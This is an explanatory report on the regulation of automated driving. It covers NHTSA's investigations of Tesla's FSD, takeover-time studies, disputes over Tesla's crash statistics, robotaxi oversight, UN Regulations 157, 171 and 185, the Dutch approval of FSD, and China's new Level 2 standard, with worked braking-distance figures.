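In 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded cameras from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made the change and what studies it did of the effect on drivers. The change could improve safety, because drivers learn to ignore an alarm that often sounds for nothing. But a silent yellow message works only if the driver looks at the screen. The agency has also asked how reducing false detections affected the number of missed ones.

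Drivers need time to respond to an alert. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 mph and asked them to take back control when there was no danger. They took a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) reviewed 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds.

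The table converts these times into distances at 30 m/s. The last column adds the 56 metres a car needs to stop if the driver then brakes hard, at 8 m/s².

| Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Distance to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s (fastest in the simulator) | 60 m | 116 m |
| 2.7 s (average in the review) | 81 m | 137 m |
| 4.6 s (median, no other task) | 138 m | 194 m |
| 6.1 s (median, while reading) | 183 m | 239 m |
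| 26 s (slowest in the simulator) | 780 m | 836 m |

The drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study didn't have to supervise the car and had no reason to hurry, so someone who is watching the road should usually take control faster. But if a stationary lorry becomes visible only 60 metres ahead, even a driver who takes control in two seconds reaches it at that moment. An alert triggered by detecting the lorry is therefore too late, so the car has to alert the driver to the poor visibility itself, before it detects an obstacle.

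### What attention monitoring measures

A cabin camera can detect whether the driver's eyes are on the road, but not whether the driver expects to have to act. A test-track experiment suggests that this expectation matters a great deal. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 106 people supervise a car that drove itself very reliably for about 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the test car didn't respond.

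Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, despite reminders or explicit instructions about the system's limits. They apparently trusted the car to deal with it. The system was older than FSD and the drive was short, so the same crash rate can't be assumed for Tesla owners. Still, the experiment shows that a driver can pass an attention check and fail to prevent a crash.

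Tesla's statements about FSD affect what drivers expect of it. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that poor visibility had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. Tesla's website states in small print that FSD requires active supervision, but Musk has posted that it "can operate in all conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while using it, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso with FSD engaged. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether each of these statements is accurate, and which activities Tesla considers acceptable at the wheel.

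Tesla has also begun to let FSD back up the driver. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) describes a September 2026 update that lets FSD switch itself on when the driver seems inattentive or has apparently switched it off by accident. FSD may also swerve to avoid a frontal collision that braking alone might not prevent, but only on highways, at speeds below 85 mph, when it detects no pedestrians or cyclists and the road is not slippery.

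These are explicit bounds of the older kind, although the pedestrian condition again depends on what the cameras detect. The accelerator has no effect during the manoeuvre and light braking doesn't cancel the manoeuvre, so the driver has to turn the wheel firmly to regain control. This makes sense if the driver is panicking or asleep. But if the car has reacted to something that isn't there, an alert driver has to notice the mistake and use the right control within a second or two.

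### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate preliminary evaluation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged. It started with 58 incidents, in which NHTSA counted 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. The latest public count, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (December 2025), is 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports from manufacturers. Some of these 80 reports may describe the same incident, and many are allegations that NHTSA hasn't confirmed.

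The reports describe cars that ran red lights, entered opposing lanes, or drove straight on from a turning lane. EVMagz notes that some of the original cases came from a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla said it had dealt with the problem.

Warnings are little help with errors like these, because software that mistakes a red light for a green one detects no problem to warn about. The driver has to notice that the car isn't slowing down. A car that brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s² from 50 km/h starts braking about 24 metres before the stop line. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² can still stop from 12 metres. A driver who trusts the car to brake therefore gets the first sign of trouble at 24 metres and has less than 0.9 seconds to notice it and start braking hard.

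The car can help the driver by showing earlier what it is about to do. If the screen displays a green light while the real one is red, an attentive driver could notice well before the braking point, but only by looking away from the road. NHTSA is assessing whether such indications are accurate, noticeable and early enough for drivers to supervise the car safely. It has also asked Tesla whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash.

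The double-parked lorry is harder still for the supervising driver, because the correct manoeuvre looks like one of the alleged violations. When the car crosses the centre line, it may be making a sensible pass or drifting into oncoming traffic. At the speeds used earlier, 20 km/h for the car and 50 km/h for an oncoming vehicle, the gap closes by 39 metres if the driver hesitates for two seconds. Braking at once would interrupt good passes, but a driver who waits to see what the car is doing may run out of room.

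Tesla's response to the investigation has been slow. In January 2026 it told NHTSA that its keyword searches had returned mostly unrelated records and that 8,313 still needed manual review, at about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA later extended the deadline for part of the response to 13 April (NHTSA, 2026). By November there was no public sign that the agency had upgraded or closed the case. A runtime checker that logged each time the car crossed a stop line on red would make such searches faster, but it would miss cases where the cameras misread the light.

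### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla defends FSD mainly by claiming that it crashes less often than human drivers. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk has shown a chart with "85% less crashes", which would make FSD almost seven times safer. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged these figures in a letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Both senators are critics of Tesla, and they draw mainly on a Reuters investigation.

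The senators object that Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many towed cars have had no airbag deployment. If airbags deployed in four of every ten crashes that ended with a tow, a system exactly as safe as the average driver would appear to have 60% fewer crashes. The senators point out that federal data includes a separate airbag category, which would allow a direct comparison.

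The senators also object that Tesla compares FSD with the average for human drivers across the whole US fleet, which includes older cars. The same Tesla models driven by hand would be a fairer benchmark.

Another objection is that Tesla's statistics can omit crashes that FSD helped cause. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active within the last five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into the wrong lane and the driver takes over and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla does not count the crash. The longer window, however, also includes crashes that a driver caused well after switching FSD off. Reporting results for both windows would show how much they depend on the choice of window.

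Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communication systems may affect the company's ability to capture some events. This gap is serious because the most violent crashes are the most likely to destroy the transmitter. Tesla also still says that FSD requires supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. Neither statement addresses the objections about airbags, vehicle age or the five-second window.

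Even a perfect comparison would measure FSD and the driver together. This is *e* × *m* in the earlier formula, and a low result may come from good software, alert drivers or both. Drivers also choose when to use the system and may switch it off where they expect trouble. Suppose FSD with a driver crashes once in 5 million miles, and the driver catches 99% of its dangerous errors. Without the driver, the same software would crash once in 50,000 miles.

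### Crashes with withheld details

Outsiders can't easily produce better statistics than Tesla's. NHTSA's reporting order doesn't require manufacturers to disclose their cars' mileage, so the crash reports can't be turned into a crash rate. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed* cites the news site Electrek's count of 264 Tesla crash reports in September 2026, a monthly record. More use of the system, later reporting or worse driving could each explain the record.

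The same article describes a crash on Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida, on 31 May 2026. A Tesla hit an overturned lorry and a man who had stopped to help the lorry's driver. He and two of the Tesla's passengers died. Tesla's report lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", but the company withheld the software version and the description of the crash. The public therefore can't tell whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, or what the system was doing.

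Another fatal crash followed in the same city on 30 September, when a Tesla left the road and hit a traffic-light pole. According to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida*, Tesla also withheld information on whether the road met the system's operating conditions, which would show whether the car was inside its ODD. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same problem of redacted records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The cause of these crashes remains unresolved, and knowing that the system was "engaged" isn't enough to establish it.

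A driver who can correct the car's mistakes can also override its correct decisions. In June 2026 a Tesla drove into a house near Houston at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (Condon, 2026) reported at the time that the driver had told police he was using the automated driving feature. The NTSB later found that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

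### Robotaxis without a supervising driver

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in a limited area of Austin in June 2025, with a company employee in the passenger seat and remote staff who could intervene. The robotaxis use only cameras and have the same end-to-end design as FSD, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service there. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that these vehicles have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. The agency is examining how Tesla certified that the vehicles meet federal safety standards.

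With nobody on board to correct the car, *m* rises to 1 for any error that neither the software nor a remote operator catches in time. A remote operator may be able to help a car that has stopped and is waiting, but one who has to notice a missed red light over a video link has the same 0.9 seconds as a driver, minus the connection delay.

A robotaxi also depends more on its ODD than a supervised car does. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that Tesla's guide for emergency services lists highways, urban roads and rural roads, by day and night, in moderate rain, fog or snow. Road types are easy to check against a map, but to tell whether fog is "moderate" the car has to measure how bad it is, which is close to the task that Tesla's detection software allegedly failed in the supervised cars. If a robotaxi misjudges the fog, there is no driver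 to notice and slow down. Tesla could reduce the risk by withdrawing the fleet when a forecast or a roadside sensor indicates fog, as Waymo does with flood warnings, though neither would warn of a sudden cloud of dust.

School zones are a simpler test of the same change. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. On 9 October it opened case DP26010 to decide whether to grant the petition, but it hasn't yet opened a defect investigation. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes, for a fleet it estimates at 1,000 vehicles. The agency's decision on the petition is due around 21 January 2027, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*.

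A supervising driver who knows the school can brake. A robotaxi has to determine the limit and whether it currently applies, which may depend on the time of day, a flashing light or whether children are present. The difference in speed matters because a car at 30 mph needs more than twice the braking distance of one at 20 mph. Tesla could store each zone and its hours in the map and apply the lower limit whenever the car can't determine if the zone is active, though the car would then sometimes drive slowly past empty schools.

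## UN regulations: from fixed numbers to a safety case

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW explains that in the European Union, an authority has to approve a vehicle before it can go on sale. The authority therefore needs written criteria for systems that nobody has yet used in everyday traffic.

WP.29, a United Nations forum for vehicle rules, writes many of those criteria. In 2020 it could express them largely as speeds, distances and times. The rules it adopted in June 2026 for automated driving systems (ADS) leave most of the numbers to the manufacturer. The manufacturer justifies them in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

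### Fixed numbers for motorway lane keeping

UN Regulation No. 157 permits automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version, in force since January 2021, capped the speed at 60 km/h, which in practice limited the function to motorway queues. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

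The road condition rules out oncoming traffic, pedestrian crossings and the need to enter the opposite lane to pass a double-parked lorry. WP.29 could set numerical requirements for much of what remained. At 60 km/h, for example, the car must keep at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front.

The rules also set fixed numbers for leaving the operational design domain (ODD). The car asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request and with braking of no more than 4 m/s². At 60 km/h the car covers 167 metres in those ten seconds and another 35 while stopping. At 130 km/h the total is about 524 metres. A map can show a motorway exit that far ahead, but a cloudburst may come without warning and leave the car driving for ten seconds in rain that its engineers excluded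 from the ODD.

### Working out a cut-in

Regulation No. 157 forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The second adjective needs a yardstick, and for a vehicle that cuts in, the regulation supplies a formula. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed *v*. The car must avoid a crash if, when the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking,

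time to collision > *v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

A car braking at 6 m/s² closes *v*²/(2 × 6) metres on the other vehicle before their speeds match. Dividing this distance by *v* gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes take full effect. The rule applies if the other vehicle holds a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

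If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and a van cuts in at 40 km/h, the closing speed is 5.56 m/s and the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. The car must not hit a van that cuts in 6 metres ahead, but at 4 metres the regulation allows that a crash may be unavoidable. For a van at 20 km/h, the threshold gap rises to 14.2 metres.

An annex also models a competent human driver, as guidance on which crashes are preventable. The model driver notices the risk once the van has drifted 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then increases to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds. In the first example, the car gains about 10 metres on the van before their speeds match.

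If the driver registers the risk 0.72 seconds before the van reaches the reference line, the car gains 4 of those metres by then. The van must therefore leave at least 6 metres at the line, compared with 4.5 under the formula, so the formula is the stricter test for this quick cut-in. The model is stricter if the van drifts over slowly and the driver registers the risk 1.5 seconds before it reaches the line, because 1.6 metres is then enough.

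Either way, a test engineer can stage the manoeuvre on a track and get a pass or a fail, whatever kind of planner the car has. But the formula doesn't cover every variation of the manoeuvre. If the van brakes at 4 m/s² as it moves over, the car needs nearly 14 metres, and the formula no longer applies because it assumes the van holds its speed. A separate requirement covers a vehicle ahead that brakes, but not if that vehicle has just cut in and used up the safety gap. WP.29 would have to add a rule for every such variation, and city streets have far more of them.

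### Who may start a manoeuvre

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. It sorts manoeuvres by who starts them. The driver may start a lane change with the indicator, or confirm one that the car proposes. Later amendments also allow the system to start manoeuvres by itself on motorways.

These categories fit a conventional system, in which engineers wrote a separate function for changing lanes. A learned planner may output only a path, so other software has to decide whether the path is a lane change, which may need the driver's consent, or a small detour round a parked van.

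The other main limit concerns the driver's attention. The car must check that the driver is engaged and warn a driver who looks away for too long, usually after five seconds at most. At 50 km/h, the car travels 69 metres in that time. If the driver still doesn't respond, the warnings escalate until the car stops assisting and brings itself to a halt.

Manufacturers must also declare the system's boundaries, the conditions in which it can't assist properly, and explain how the car detects them and informs the driver. A boundary such as "dense fog" requires the car to recognise when it has reached it, and US investigators doubt that Tesla's system can detect such conditions.

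### Tesla's exemption

RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in April 2026. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements under Regulation No. 171 and Article 39 exemptions in the EU's type-approval law. Article 39 lets a national authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the manufacturer shows that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. Such an approval is provisional until the EU decides, and applies only in the country that grants it and in any other member state that chooses to recognise it.

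Under the approval, FSD remains a Level 2 system. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it at once, and sensors check their eyes and whether their hands are free. A driver who is repeatedly inattentive temporarily loses access to the system. RDW stresses that the European software differs from the American version, so evidence about one doesn't transfer directly to the other, including both the reassuring American statistics and the American crash investigations.

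The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, questioned the decision within a week. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC argues that the system appears to go beyond even the next planned version of Regulation No. 171. Its questions include whether RDW tested the system at night, how the car responds to a driver holding a phone, and how RDW assessed the risk that drivers come to trust the system too much over weeks or months.

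RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, answers some of this. RDW made more than 1,000 test runs of its own over more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD and had its own data experts review Tesla's statistics. RDW weakened its general claim from saying in April that the system was safer than other driver assistance to saying in June that it was "at least as safe".

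That claim is based on a comparison between test vehicles with FSD and recent Teslas without it. The News' *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that in Tesla's published evidence, the company's professional engineers drove the FSD cars while ordinary owners drove the others. The FSD sample was too small to compare crash rates, so Tesla used substitutes such as hard braking, honking and indicator use. Researchers told Reuters that some of these are poor signs of danger.

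The choice of drivers also affects the crash rate. With the same software, an owner who misses one in 100 dangerous errors will crash ten times as often as a professional who misses one in 1,000.

Experience since the approval is more relevant, because the drivers are owners. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents", a term RDW doesn't define in its explanation. But at the US road death rate, human drivers would cause only about 0.18 deaths over that distance, so a record without deaths is almost no evidence about fatal crashes. The cars also averaged only 600 kilometres each, too little to show whether owners become complacent. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually, which should help answer that question.

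Outsiders can't check most of the underlying evidence. RDW cites commercial confidentiality. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed.

The approved system could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, a restriction that is easy to check and shows how much the details of an approval matter. On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla, including a cut in this margin to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In a 50 km/h zone, this lowers the highest speed from 75 to 55 km/h. At a braking rate of 4 m/s², the braking distance drops from 54 to 29 metres. RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, for the car's display and manual.

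The approval will be valid throughout the EU only if 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the population, vote for it. By late September, seven countries, including the Netherlands, had accepted it, and together they have about 12% of the population, according to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister supports fast approval. Germany would add about 19 percentage points, so Tesla would still need several other large countries. The responsible committee discussed the request in October without voting. It may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

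Regulation No. 171 therefore didn't set the outer limit of Tesla's system. Where the software went beyond the written categories, RDW applied a general test of equivalent safety, and the result depended on Tesla's evidence and RDW's ability to assess it. The new UN rules make this kind of assessment the normal procedure for automated driving.

### The framework of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted two texts with matching technical requirements for Level 3 and above, one for each of two UN agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply a regulation accept one another's approvals. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which leaves each country to write the rules into its own law.

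| Instrument | What it covers | Legal effect | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping (Level 3) | Approval in one country counts in the others that apply it | January 2021; up to 130 km/h since January 2023 |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Same | September 2024 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving systems | Same | About 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object |
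| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Automated driving systems | Countries start their own process of adopting it | Registered on 24 June 2026; no common date on the road |

The treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" until the rules took effect, which is wrong for this regulation.

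The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) record that twelve parties, including the EU, China and the United States, voted for the global regulation and three abstained. A yes vote doesn't put the text into force domestically. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the text, and must give written reasons if it decides it can't. China has said its national rule builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

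### What a manufacturer has to show

A manufacturer first describes the ODD, then has to show how the car behaves in it under normal conditions, in critical situations such as another driver's sudden mistake, and when part of the system fails. In all three, the system must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver".

That wording comes from the draft of early 2026, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US industry's main trade body, quotes in its comments to NHTSA. Other clauses are just as broad. One provides that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions", without the word "preventable" that qualifies the duty in Regulation No. 157. Another requires the system to comply with traffic rules. Read strictly, this could keep a car behind a double-parked lorry if passing means crossing a solid line, even where a police officer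 would expect drivers to go round.

A few provisions are as concrete as the older rules. The draft has the car "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision. Waymo's cars lacked a similar rule to stay stopped at school buses. At Level 3, the car must keep checking that the person who may have to take over is awake and correctly seated.

The UN's 2024 guidelines on automated driving, which preceded the regulation, set out general duties for leaving the ODD. The system should recognise the boundaries of its ODD, refuse to start outside them and anticipate foreseeable exits. If an ODD condition stops holding while the car is driving, the system should carry out a fallback. The regulation calls the end of a fallback a "mitigated risk condition". A May 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, put a deceleration of 4 m/s² into a table on fallbacks, and the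 working party adopted a revised version of that proposal. None of these duties specifies how far ahead the car must detect the boundary.

The draft takes a similar approach to situations that the manufacturer hasn't tested. The safety case must address those that are "reasonably foreseeable", but the Alliance points out that the draft doesn't establish how many scenarios are "sufficient" or how to measure foreseeability. A hay bale on a country road at harvest time is foreseeable, but the manufacturer and the assessor have to decide whether a hay bale beside an unlit trailer in fog counts as a separate situation.

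In May 2026, a group called Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of road users should include animals, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The working party put off the question, noting that an annex already lists animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour.

The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulator is credible, including the qualifications of the people who run it. The Alliance finds that excessive, but a regulator has good reason to examine the simulator before accepting its results, because simulation missed real failures in the model-car experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues. Authorities may also run their own confirmatory tests, though the draft leaves this to each country.

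The company must also have a safety management system, meaning documented procedures and named responsibilities for finding and dealing with risks throughout the vehicle's life. Authorities audit this system. Once the cars are in use, the company must monitor them and report serious events, which under the draft include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow.

### Outcomes or thresholds

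Requirements of this kind suit learned planners because they don't depend on how the software works. An assessor can apply the same test to a modular system, an end-to-end model or a combination of the two. The car industry's international associations praised the texts for ensuring safety "while maintaining flexibility for innovation". The EU had already moved partly towards this approach. Its earlier rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, supplement performance tests with the manufacturer's own documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

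The new rules' flexibility could let two companies judge the same crash differently, because each can compare its system with a different model of a human driver. Regulation No. 157 specifies its driver's timing to a hundredth of a second. Proposed guidance for the new rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers explain how they interpret "competent and careful" and doesn't presume that any approach is better than another. Suppose one company models a driver who starts to brake after 1.15 seconds, as in Regulation No. 157, and another allows 1.75 seconds. In the earlier cut-in, the first driver needs a gap of 10 metres on registering the risk and the second needs 13.3. If the van leaves 12 metres, the first company would class the crash as preventable and the second would class it as unavoidable. The final guidance may narrow such differences, but it can't create new obligations.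 WP.29 won't vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The Alliance's sharpest criticism is about the assessors, because it claims that no country currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisages. It also notes that the draft requires an independent review without specifying the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer. The Alliance has an interest here, since its members would rather certify their own cars, but it still supported the regulation's adoption. Its complaints are also in tension, because it objects both to missing thresholds and to detailed requirements.

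The Dutch case suggests that the worry about capacity is justified. RDW needed more than 18 months for one Level 2 system with a driver as backup. According to The News' account of the Reuters investigation, Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill for five months of RDW's work, and RDW offered a less thorough review. RDW replied that it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently. A fixed threshold is harder to bargain over, because a car that hits the van at a gap of 6 metres has failed.

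### A safety case for heavy rain

A fragment of a safety case, with invented numbers, shows where the manufacturer and the assessor need skill. The case covers a driverless car on rural roads with a limit of 80 km/h.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In rain of up to 25 mm an hour, the car can stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle in its lane. |
| Argument | With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the car needs 73 metres to stop from 80 km/h, so its sensors must detect the vehicle further away than that. |
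| Evidence | In 60 track runs under artificial rain, the sensors detected the vehicle at 90 metres or more every time. The simulator gives similar distances. |
| Gap | The tests didn't include standing water, spray from lorries or heavier rain. |

Even with 17 metres to spare, 60 successes in 60 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. More simulated runs help only if the simulator reproduces both the usual distances and the rare failures.

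Engineers can close the gap for standing water with a numerical speed limit. If standing water reduces braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 110 metres to stop from 80 km/h, which is 20 metres more than the demonstrated range of its sensors. At 72 km/h, it needs exactly 90 metres. The manufacturer can therefore cap the speed in heavy rain at 72 km/h, or lower if it wants a margin, and a runtime checker can enforce the cap.

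Spray is a harder case. It is foreseeable, since every lorry on a wet road throws it up, but the track runs didn't include it. Spray can hide a stationary vehicle until the lorry in front swerves round it. The manufacturer could test with a lorry, or have the car measure how far it can see and slow down when that distance shrinks. An assessor will insist on one or the other if they have thought about spray, but may otherwise accept the 60 runs.

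Rain above 25 mm an hour is outside the ODD, so the claim doesn't cover it. The car still has to detect that the rain has passed the limit, and a rural road may have no safe place to stop for a kilometre or more. Driving one kilometre at 40 km/h takes 90 seconds. The safety case therefore needs another claim, with its own evidence, for driving through rain that the first claim excludes.

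## China and California: specific limits set by government

Under the UN rules, manufacturers propose figures such as a top speed in heavy rain, and assessors can challenge them. China has set many such figures itself for driver assistance, along with pass-or-fail track tests. California regulates driverless fleets mainly through permits, and rules adopted in April 2026 also let local authorities close an area to them in an emergency.

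China issued two mandatory standards in the summer of 2026, and manufacturers may not make, import or sell cars that don't comply. GB 47955-2026 covers Level 2 systems. The industry ministry announced it on 2 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). GB 44721-2026 covers Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect six months later. The Level 2 standard affects far more people. According to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*, 70% of new passenger cars in China in 2026 had a Level 2 system.

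### Two fatal crashes

After a fatal crash in March 2025 involving a Xiaomi car in assisted driving mode, Beijing warned leading carmakers that it would enforce safety rules more tightly, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The article doesn't include official findings or say how much warning the driver had, so readers can't tell from it which of the new requirements might have prevented the crash.

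The second crash happened in October 2025, when a Changan Qiyuan A07 was travelling with driver assistance on an expressway in Jiangxi province. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the car failed to detect a semi-trailer that had broken down in its lane. The collision killed a family of three. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the official investigation named the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system as the primary causes. But the crash also depended on the car failing to detect the trailer, and a standard can address both the driver's inattention and the missed detection.

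Work on the Level 2 standard had started in January 2024, before either crash. The Level 2 figures below come from the official notes to the September 2025 consultation draft, the National Automotive Standardization Technical Committee's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), which give the fullest public explanation of the standard's tests. Some figures may differ in the final standard, because the ministry consulted on a later draft in April 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026).

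### An overturned car at 120 km/h

The draft separates systems that keep to one lane, systems that change lanes when the driver asks, and navigation systems that follow a route. The first two may run only on motorways and urban expressways. Navigation systems may also run in cities, if they can at least drive straight through a junction and respond to traffic lights.

The draft has 46 track tests, and a car that can use the system in the dark repeats 16 of them at night. In one of these, an overturned car lies on a straight road. The test car approaches at the highest speed a driver can select, for example 120 km/h. The system must be active, and the test car must not hit the overturned car. Automatic emergency braking may help it pass the test.

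The table shows how far away the car must detect the obstacle if it responds in half a second and then brakes to a stop.

| Highest selectable speed | Normal braking (4 m/s²) | Emergency braking (8 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 73 m | 42 m |
| 100 km/h | 110 m | 62 m |
| 120 km/h | 156 m | 86 m |

A car whose sensors recognise an overturned vehicle only from 70 metres will fail the test at 120 km/h, but it can pass if the manufacturer caps the selectable speed at 100 km/h. The committee tests at the top selectable speed because the speeds a system offers should match what it can handle. This sets a numerical limit that doesn't depend on how the planner works.

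Because emergency braking counts, a car can pass the test even if its learned planner never responds to the obstacle. The test car's occupants are equally safe either way, but on a busy motorway an emergency stop from 120 km/h puts the car at risk from the traffic behind. A planner that slowed down earlier would avoid that risk.

A second set of track tests checks for known weaknesses in perception. In one, a cardboard box lies in the lane while a vehicle blocks the lane beside it. In another, a child steps out from behind a vehicle. In a third, a car stands at an angle inside a tunnel, where the light changes suddenly. Systems are also tested in rain and fog, but only if the manufacturer designed them to run in those conditions.

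The draft treats the edges of the operational design domain more flexibly. If a system can't measure a boundary directly, the manufacturer must explain how it stays safe. In the committee's example of heavy dust, a system that can't measure visibility could stay off when dirt covers its sensors or when it detects too little of the lane markings. This is a practical answer to the problem US investigators raised about Tesla's cameras, but how well it works depends on the threshold the manufacturer chooses.

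The speed rules are less open to interpretation. They prohibit a driver from setting a standing margin that takes the car's target speed above the detected limit, whereas the Dutch approval of Tesla's system allows such a margin.

### Thirteen seconds without hands on the wheel

The draft requires navigation systems to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The table gives the latest permitted time for each step, counted from when the driver lets go or looks away.

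| Step | Hands off, eyes on the road | Eyes off the road, hands on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First reminder | 10 s | 5 s |
| Stronger reminder | 20 s | 8 s |
| Warning to take control at once | Not required | 13 s |
| Car begins to stop itself | 30 s | 23 s |

If the Changan driver's 13 seconds ended at the impact and the driver was watching the road, the draft would have guaranteed one reminder, three seconds before the collision. Three seconds is close to the average takeover time Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found, so it leaves almost no time to brake. A driver who had looked away for the whole 13 seconds would have received two reminders, and the warning to take control would have been due at impact. The car would not have begun to stop itself in either case.

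Manufacturers can warn drivers sooner than required, but the required warning times alone would probably not have prevented this crash. Detecting the trailer might have prevented it. The overturned-car test makes detection more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because a model can learn to recognise a car on its side and still miss a stalled semi-trailer, which looks quite different.

The draft is also meant to change drivers' habits. The system must lock itself for at least 30 minutes after one automatic stop, two warnings to take control immediately, or three stronger reminders within half an hour. However, if the system gives its reminders as late as the draft permits, a driver who lets go of the wheel for 13 seconds at a time while watching the road never gets a stronger reminder, and so never triggers the lock. Each time it starts, the car must also use biometrics or a personal account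 to check that the driver has completed training in the system.

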